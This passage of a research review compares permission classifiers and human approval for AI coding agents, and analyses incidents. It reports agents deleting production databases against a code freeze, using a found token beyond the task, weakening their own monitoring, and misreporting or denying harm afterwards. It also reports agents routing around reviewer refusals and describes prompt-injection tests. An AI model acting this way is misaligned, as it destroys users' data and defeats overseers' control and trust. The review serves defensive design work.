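| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Share of flagged sessions with such harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

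The published percentages could come from such a pattern if, for instance, auto-mode sessions ran longer and so included more harmless actions for the safety systems to flag. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions in each group or the share of all sessions that were flagged, so outsiders can't check this.

Users also choose the mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode when making such changes. If many users do the same, manual sessions contain more opportunities for serious harm, regardless of which check is better. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers avoids both problems by giving people and the classifier the same commands.

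In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against auto mode. This is limited evidence of the classifier's effect, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost as well with all permission checks switched off, when 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average. OpenAI's automatic review made a clear difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where it cut the attack success rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

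### Automatic review in Codex and Cursor

Codex runs a command without review if it stays within the sandbox's limits. According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review reviews a command only when the agent asks to exceed those limits. Auto-review also checks MCP calls that need approval because of their annotations or the user's settings, so the tool author's label can still determine whether a call gets reviewed.

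*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent found another way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

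In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. It refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories, but 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer judged most of the additional misses not serious enough to block, and that they often agreed with it. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved, so it seldom blocks actions that users would allow. Those requests were not necessarily harmless, since users approve nearly everything.

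Cursor sends the calls that allowlists and the sandbox don't cover to a small, fast model that can open files, for example to read a script before the agent runs it. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a test set of 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of Cursor's internal sessions, plus synthetic dangerous cases. They ran the same cases repeatedly and treated inconsistent answers as a sign that the instructions were unclear. They don't publish a miss rate.

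| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reads, project edits | Actions the sandbox allows | Allowlisted calls, sandboxed commands |
| Can the classifier open files? | No | Yes, but it rarely does | Yes |
| Share blocked | 0.4% of employees' calls | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Published miss rate for overreach | 17%, real actions | 9.7%, synthetic actions | None |

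The last two rows aren't comparable enough to rank the products. Codex's 1% would be 0.07% if it included the actions that stayed in the sandbox, and synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

### Independent tests with unclear requests

The first independent test of auto mode produced much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests that had a clear goal but left the permitted targets or the level of risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope.

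Part of the problem was that tier 2 let edits inside the project run without going through the classifier. These edits made up 93 (36.8%) of the 253 actions that changed something. When a command for deleting stored files was unavailable, the agents often edited the records directly, with much the same effect. A designer who lets edits run freely because they are easy to undo should therefore check what other programs do with the edited files. Even among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of those outside the permitted scope and blocked 31.9% of those within it.

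Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same requests to find out why classifiers fail on them. They tested Qwen Code and newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and counted only actions that reached the classifier. In this set-up, Codex reviewed commands that change something even when they ran inside the sandbox, where Auto-review normally doesn't check them.

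| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked permitted actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones. Claude Code did better, but none of the three showed a statistically significant ability to tell the two kinds of action apart. The samples are small, and the decisions are unstable. When Claude Code's 24 out-of-scope actions were resubmitted twice, it approved 10 the first time and 16 the second.

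The main cause was missing information. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope cases, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. For example, a user asked the agent to remove old files from certain experiments, but the benchmark allowed it to remove only that user's own files. A careful person with the same information might have made the same mistake.

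Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, such as a particular person's files in a particular environment. On the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell to 8%, Qwen Code's to 20% and Codex's to between 20% and 26% over two runs. All three blocked no more than 3% of permitted actions. Switching to a stronger classifier model hadn't produced a similar gain. It did reduce Claude Code's misses, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block.

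The extra sentence also changed what the agents did. In 384 new runs, none proposed an out-of-scope action, so stating the limits may help more by guiding the agent than by helping the classifier. However, the researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will leave some limits out.

Some errors remained because the classifier weighed an action's consequences against the user's consent. Codex rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the added sentences, it rated 76 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually noting that the action was reversible or small. A low-risk class is a reasonable ground for not asking the user, but a poor one for overriding a limit the user has stated.

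### Judging the effect instead of the command

Clear permission doesn't help if the classifier can't see what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A call with exactly the same text deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because each project has its own instructions for the command.

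The system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It then gives a classifier a short report of what changed, which files the command read and whether it tried to use the network. If the classifier approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and on 102 harmless twins with the same request and command. They also ran 682 broader tasks. In Claude Code, they compared the built-in classifier with Caper:

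| Measure | Auto mode's classifier | Caper in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | 62.7% | 6.9% |
| Harmless twins blocked | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Broader tasks that ended in harm | 14.8% | 10.0% |

The researchers designed Caper, so they have a stake in the outcome. They ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the first column doesn't measure auto mode with Anthropic's own models. But the models were the same in both columns, so comparing the two is more informative than either figure alone.

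Caper's trial runs work only for effects it can reverse. Caper blocks network access during a trial run because it can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy. The office assistant could use Caper to check a script that tidies the invoices folder, but not to find out what `send_email` or `pay_invoice` will do.

### Class rules on top of the classifier

Many people still use fixed rules for those calls. A manager at Garner Health, one of the customers Vorwerck interviewed, configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, deny the most dangerous deletion commands outright. These rules correspond to the communicate and destroy classes. Anthropic chose the customers, so the examples don't show how common such rules are.

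The products have similar rules. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes an optional protection that stops the agent from deleting files automatically, even in a mode that would otherwise allow it. In Claude Code, an MCP tool's author can mark it as requiring user interaction, so that every call prompts the user instead of going to the classifier. If `pay_invoice` were marked this way, a person would see the amount and the payee even when the conversation clearly seemed to authorise the payment.

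## Experiments on people who approve calls and write permission rules

A rule that prompts the user before every `pay_invoice` call helps only if the user reads the amount and the payee. Tiered approval assumes that people review calls more carefully when the host prompts them less often and about more consequential calls. Several experiments are relevant to this assumption, but none tests it directly.

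### One planted command per session

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what it told them was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

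The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

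Adding these testers as a second check behind the classifier would have stopped only 6 more commands. The testers refused about 5% of the commands the classifier missed and 15% of those it blocked, so commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but so could differences between testers. Only testers who had already answered 50 prompts saw late commands, and some of them may have been hasty from the start.

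Planting one dangerous command per tester resembles real work, where such commands are rare, and avoids the suspicion that an earlier one might have raised. With 1,053 testers, sampling error is only about 2 percentage points either way. But the testers had nothing of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that the vendor wouldn't let them wreck anything important.

Research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews a laboratory study in which 53% of participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. Developers may therefore guard their own production database better than the 13.6% suggests. The setting explains the decline less convincingly, since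 it was just as artificial at the start of a session.

The experiment also doesn't measure false alarms. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%.

### Refusing commands and refusing plans

Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan is one large decision about a job, while the same job may involve dozens of permission prompts, so the gap is consistent with the idea that people give more thought to fewer, larger decisions.

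It doesn't prove that idea, because the two kinds of refusal can mean different things. A user may reject a plan because another approach seems better. Most commands are routine, and if only 3% were unwanted, a perfectly careful user would reject only 3%. A refusal rate measures attention only when someone knows which requests deserved refusal, as Anthropic did in its experiment. The 3% figure also leaves out many people who were tired of prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

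People can also get used to making large decisions. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code changes submitted by AI agents. Approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, although the typical change was no smaller. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same period. The researchers think habituation under a growing workload best explains the rise, though some reviewers may have learned which agents deserved trust.

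### What developers say they check

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, but 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Tiered approval needs people to review more consequential actions more closely, and this difference is in that direction, but about a fifth of developers still often approve reading sensitive files without close review.

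Developers who knew about the risks reported reviewing actions less carefully. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. All these figures are self-reported, and people may well overstate how carefully they read.

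### Rules that users wrote in advance

A user who writes rules beforehand could avoid deciding while tired or busy. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day of emails, errands and travel. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond what the tasks required, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

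The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let 8 of the required actions run and sent the other 10 actions, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group began by writing four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

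| | Asked about everything | Model screened first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts about overreach that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules stopped the least overreach. After adjustment, they stopped 20 percentage points less of it than those who decided on every action, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32 points. The difference between them and the second group was less certain. Yan added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

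Most rules left the decision until the agent tried to act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Every action involving private data in the simulation was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate there, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known this in advance, so their choice was understandable.

In this group, 148 of the 245 overreaching actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them at a prompt, and "allow" rules permitted only 15. Of the overreaching actions that reached participants as prompts, 56 matched examples to which they had answered "never" before the simulation. Participants still approved 24 of these.

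Counting the automatic decisions too, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead in this group, against 40% among people who decided on everything. The group's high approval rate therefore isn't simply due to the strictest people choosing "never" and seeing fewer prompts. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan's data can't show whether it did. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

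The individual actions also show how loosely approval followed consequence class:

| Overreaching action | Class | Approved when asked about everything | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | Communicate | 88% | 100% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | Communicate | 21% | 48% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | Transact | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | Destroy | 35% | 59% |
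| Read private messages | Read | 35% | 74% |

People who decided on every action approved a permanent deletion as often as a $12 purchase, and they treated two actions in the communicate class very differently. Some approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might welcome the insurance. Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as overreach, even if the participant was happy with it.

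### What a warning shows

How a host asks for approval can matter as well as how often it asks. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. People don't ignore every warning. In the standard versions, they clicked through between 7% and 23% of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. When the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, they clicked through 33.0% of Firefox's warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's.

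Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and took three clicks to bypass, while Chrome's took one. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks explain the gap, because 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. They also identify two causes unrelated to the warnings' appearance. Chrome blocked some important sites outright, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Firefox remembered exceptions, so a person who left one faulty site but visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Stronger evidence that design matters came later, when Google redesigned Chrome's warning and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

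An agent's approval prompt can fail by leaving out relevant facts. In 31 of the 290 user reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The missing fact may also come from several steps earlier. Suppose a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals, but planted text makes the agent copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`. The request to send that file to the auditor looks harmless because it names an approved recipient and a permitted tool.

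Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested prompts for such cases on 80 volunteers. Each person used one of four screens to judge six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
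| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The gain from the last step, which only reorganised them, could be due to chance. Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to read closely. People who rarely see a harmful request might read less closely.

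The better screens also took about twice as long, which gives designers a reason to use tiers even if tiers don't make anyone more attentive. At 33 seconds each, the office assistant's 100 monthly prompts for emails, payments and deletions would take 55 minutes, while prompts for all 1,000 calls would take more than nine hours.

### Tiered against uniform prompting

No published experiment seems to have compared how many dangerous calls agent users stop when some get tiered prompts and others get a prompt for every call. Yan's first two groups come closest. Both saw prompts for the same seven overreaching actions, but the first group also saw eleven other prompts and the second saw three. The second group stopped a slightly smaller share of the overreaching actions, a difference small enough to be chance, so the result doesn't show that fewer prompts made people more careful. The first group's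 eighteen prompts were probably too few to cause much fatigue, and a model chose which prompts to remove for the second group without using consequence tiers.

Hospitals have also tried tiering the alerts that warn doctors when they order a risky combination of drugs. AHRQ's *Impact of Tiering on Inpatient DDI Alerts* (2007), a slide from a US health agency's conference, compares two medical centres that used the same drug database. Staff accepted 29% of alerts at the centre that sorted them into three tiers, and 10% at the centre where every alert interrupted their work. The centres may have differed in other ways.

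A change within one hospital had much less effect. In *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), a Baltimore hospital switched off its intermediate-severity alerts and kept the severe ones. Among orders that triggered a single alert, acceptance of drug-interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. The rise may not mean that staff paid closer attention, because the 2.1% covered both severe and intermediate alerts, while the 3.9% covered only severe ones. If staff had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, the published figures would be about the same.

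Simulations can't settle the question either. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compares several prompting policies using simulated users who become more likely to approve with each prompt, and the best policy depends on how quickly the users are assumed to tire.

Tiered approval has to gain enough attention to make up for the dangerous calls that never reach the user. Let m be the share of dangerous calls that run without a prompt, and let u and t be the shares of prompted dangerous calls that people stop under uniform and tiered prompting. Tiers stop more dangerous calls if

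t × (1 − m) > u

In the office assistant's month, 4 of the 20 dangerous calls are edits that run without a prompt, so m is 0.2. If people stop 5% of dangerous calls under uniform prompting, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, tiers do better if t is above 6.25%. If t reached the early-session rate of 17%, the user would stop about 3 of the 20 calls instead of 1. If attention didn't improve, tiers would do slightly worse than asking every time.

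A direct test would randomly assign people to the two schemes and have them do work they care about, in sessions long enough to tire them. It would also have to count refusals of harmless calls and settle in advance which calls are dangerous. That last step is hard, since the reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky.

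## Reported incidents and the class each call would have received

The reviewers in that last study disagreed about which actions were risky, but an incident report starts from a call that did damage or nearly did. A reader can then infer the call's class and what the usual rule for that class would have done. Five cases have enough published detail for this. Two are losses that the companies involved have confirmed, and three are internal near misses that Anthropic described in August 2026. None of the hosts used the five classes, so the last two columns are a reconstruction.

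| Case | Task | Call | What followed | Class | Does the usual rule hold it for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Build an app, with all changes frozen | A command that changes the database to match the code | Loss of 1,206 executives' records, later restored | Write by its name, destroy in effect | Only if the host knows the target |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work on a test version | A request to delete a storage volume | An outage of more than 30 hours, data later recovered | Destroy | Yes |
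| Public report | Upload a report to an internal drive | Publish it on a public code-sharing site | The classifier blocked it | Communicate | Yes |
| Mass process kill | Not published | Stop processes across about 2,000 pods (units of a computing cluster) | The classifier blocked it | Destroy | Yes |
| Cloud role | Set up read-only access to billing | Use a role with full control of the account | The classifier blocked it | Write | No |

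A reviewer might still have approved a call marked "yes" in the last column, since Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven. The decision would have depended largely on what the approval prompt showed.

### Replit: a misread environment

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the development platform Replit. SaaStr writes that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters during a code freeze. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, it still ran `npm run db:push`, and Lemkin lost the production database. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025).

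The database toolmaker Prisma describes "push" commands as a way to make a database match the structure defined in the code, intended for development. On a test copy, such a command is an ordinary write. But Replit then used one database for previews, testing and production, so the command destroyed live records. Lemkin hadn't known that the database was shared. If a prompt had shown him only the command, he couldn't have seen which database it would change, though he would probably have refused it because of the freeze.

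Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested whether the shared database could cause such a loss. They rebuilt the incident offline in two versions, with tests that used the production database in the first and a temporary database in the second. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the first version and in none of the 15 with the second. The harmful step in this reconstruction was running the project's tests to check a bug fix, so the result supports the shared database as a cause but doesn't confirm what happened in Lemkin's session.

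The reconstruction also shows that users can approve a harmful call when the prompt omits its consequences. A user who has asked for a bug fix would gladly approve running the tests, unless the prompt included a warning that the tests would empty a production table.

Repeating the rule to the agent doesn't help much. Wang and colleagues tested each model on the reconstructed incidents it had repeated most often, in which 85% to 98% of sessions ended in harm. Restating the rule in the user's message lowered that range to 67% to 80%. Adding a note after each tool output to name the hazard and its consequence worked better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, and the other four models each did so in at most 62% of theirs.

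Replit has since changed the environment. According to its documentation, a published app gets its own production database, separate from the one used in development. With that separation, a push to the development database is only a write.

### PocketOS: a correct label that nobody enforced

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes the deletion of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a login failed. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a `volumeDelete` request to Railway, which hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that Crane later confirmed the data had been recovered,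 and Railway has confirmed both the deletion and the recovery.

The class of this call was clear from its name, which contains "delete", and from Railway's documentation, which warned that it would permanently delete the volume and all its data. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee quotes that warning to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. But the warning was only text for people to read, and the programming interface ran any authenticated request at once. Abdelwahab says in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that it did so because deployment scripts relied on that behavior. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion.

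Crane doesn't say which of Cursor's approval settings the company used, so it's unclear whether Cursor should have prompted for approval. A prompt would have shown the volume's identifier but not its environment. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and a hurried person could have guessed the same. The better reason to refuse was that nobody had asked for a deletion.

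The agent had gained the power to delete through an earlier call, when it opened the file containing the token. That call was a read, which the usual rule lets run without a prompt. A rule for sensitive data might have stopped the agent there. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete a database. Crane writes that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says that it did, but admits that the easiest route produced one with more access than the work required. Either way, a token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion without an approval prompt.

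Railway now also delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours. Crane contacted the company within ten minutes, so the delay would have been long enough in this case.

An incident with the personal assistant OpenClaw involved a similar gap. Its user had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. Wang and colleagues report that OpenClaw lost this instruction when it condensed its context, and then deleted more than 200 emails. The approval requirement existed only in the conversation, so condensing the context could remove it.

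### Near misses with general-purpose commands

The PocketOS deletion also belongs with the failures of general-purpose tools, because the agent sent its request through `curl`, a shell command that can also fetch a web page. A host that classified calls only by tool would have identified the deletion only as a shell call. Two of Anthropic's near misses probably went through the shell too, since coding agents usually do such things with commands.

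The failed upload of the report and the attempt to publish it both send a file somewhere, and only the destination makes the second dangerous. The task was to store the report internally, so a preview that named the public site would have given the user a good chance of noticing the problem.

The mass process kill would have been harder to judge from a prompt. Anthropic says Claude had also queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. A short command can do this if it selects its targets by a pattern, so the prompt would have to show how many jobs the command would stop. Even a correct "destroy" label might not have saved the jobs, because the attempt came in a long-running session and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

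Anthropic chose these examples for an article recommending its classifier. They show that the classifier can stop serious actions in several classes, but the article doesn't compare them with similar actions that the classifier allowed.

### When the label itself is wrong

The cloud role is the only case in the table that the usual rule would have allowed. Claude was asked for read-only billing access but chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Under the five classes, setting up access is a reversible write, so the host would have run the call and logged it.

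That tier is too low for a role grant, because whoever holds the role can do anything in the account, including deleting databases or the log. Revoking the role doesn't undo what someone did with it in the meantime. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers OpenAI's disclosure that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. Weakening monitoring is also a configuration write that belongs in the highest tier. A designer can handle both cases with one extra rule that puts any change to permissions, credentials, logging or approval settings in the highest tier, however easy it is to undo.

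A label can also be wrong because the tool's author has hidden something the tool does. Wang and colleagues rebuilt an incident in which a mail server secretly added a recipient to each message, and GPT-5.6-luna sent mail through the server in all three sessions. "Communicate" was still the correct class in this case, but a preview based on the call's arguments would have shown only the recipient the user expected, so even a careful user would have approved the call.

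In another reconstructed case, a tool changed after the user had approved it. When approval was tied to the tool's name, 15 of 16 sessions ended in harm. When the host tied approval to a fingerprint of the tool's description and checked the fingerprint at every call, none of the 16 sessions did. This check wouldn't detect a change to the server's code if the description stayed the same.

Hidden behaviour seems to cause real damage less often than the kinds of failure seen at Replit and PocketOS. Among 72 incidents with real-world harm, Wang and colleagues attributed 23 mainly to a wrong target and 21 to unchecked authority, where an agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require. Another 10 involved agents exceeding their task, and 7 involved agents ignoring instructions. Malicious or altered tools were therefore the main cause of at most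 11. Language models assigned these labels, though one of the researchers agreed with the assigned cause in all 30 incidents checked.

### What case reports can't show

Incident reports are a poor guide to how often such events happen. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an event enters a public database only if someone detects the harm, recognises it as a failure of AI, records it and reports it, and the people who run the database then find the report and consider it relevant. Dramatic events with vocal victims are more likely to be included. A deletion that a user refused is usually left out, because there was no harm to detect.

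Published incident reports tend to be severe. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rated 326 of 547 incidents with coding assistants (60%) as high or critical, while only 0.8% of the ordinary calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. The two figures measure different things, but a designer who treated published incidents as typical would greatly overestimate how often calls cause serious harm.

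Incident reports can't show whether approval works. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public disclosures. Among records in which a generative system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants that needed approval and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. This difference isn't good evidence for approval, because the approval group contained only one attack or attempt in the wild and one accidental failure. The rest were vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, which seldom harm anyone whatever the system's approval rule. In the full catalogue, only 5 of 285 such records involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202.

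The number of reports can also hide a large benefit of approval. Suppose 100 companies require approval and 10 don't, and each company's agent attempts 10 harmful calls a year. If reviewers refuse 90% of these calls, 100 harmful calls go ahead in each group. If one in ten becomes public, each group produces 10 reports. The count leaves out the 900 harmful calls that approval prevented.

The details of a report may be unreliable too. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against more detailed sources. They corrected 76, found 2 that the sources contradicted, and couldn't confirm another 7. An agent's own explanation is especially weak evidence. Replit's agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, which was false. A model generates text like the PocketOS "confession" from patterns in its training data and the conversation, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle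 I was given'* points out. In the rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

Researchers can rebuild an incident to test an approval rule repeatedly against the same danger. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, none of the five models caused harm in 27 sessions each. But this user approved only what the task asked for and never got tired, so the result is close to the best that approval could achieve. With GPT-5.6-luna, the agent also finished a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27, or 26%) than without any defence (94 of 234, or 40%), though the mix of tasks may have differed.

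Records of near misses would help more, and companies hold most of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders can't analyse incidents recorded only in developers' internal databases. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) contrasts fields like this one with aviation, which has a mature system for confidential reports, and recommends working with the organisations that run AI systems to obtain their audit data. Near-miss records alone wouldn't be enough, since NASA says even its aviation reports can't be used to estimate how often events happen. A host would also have to count all the calls in each class, the prompts it showed and the calls users refused.
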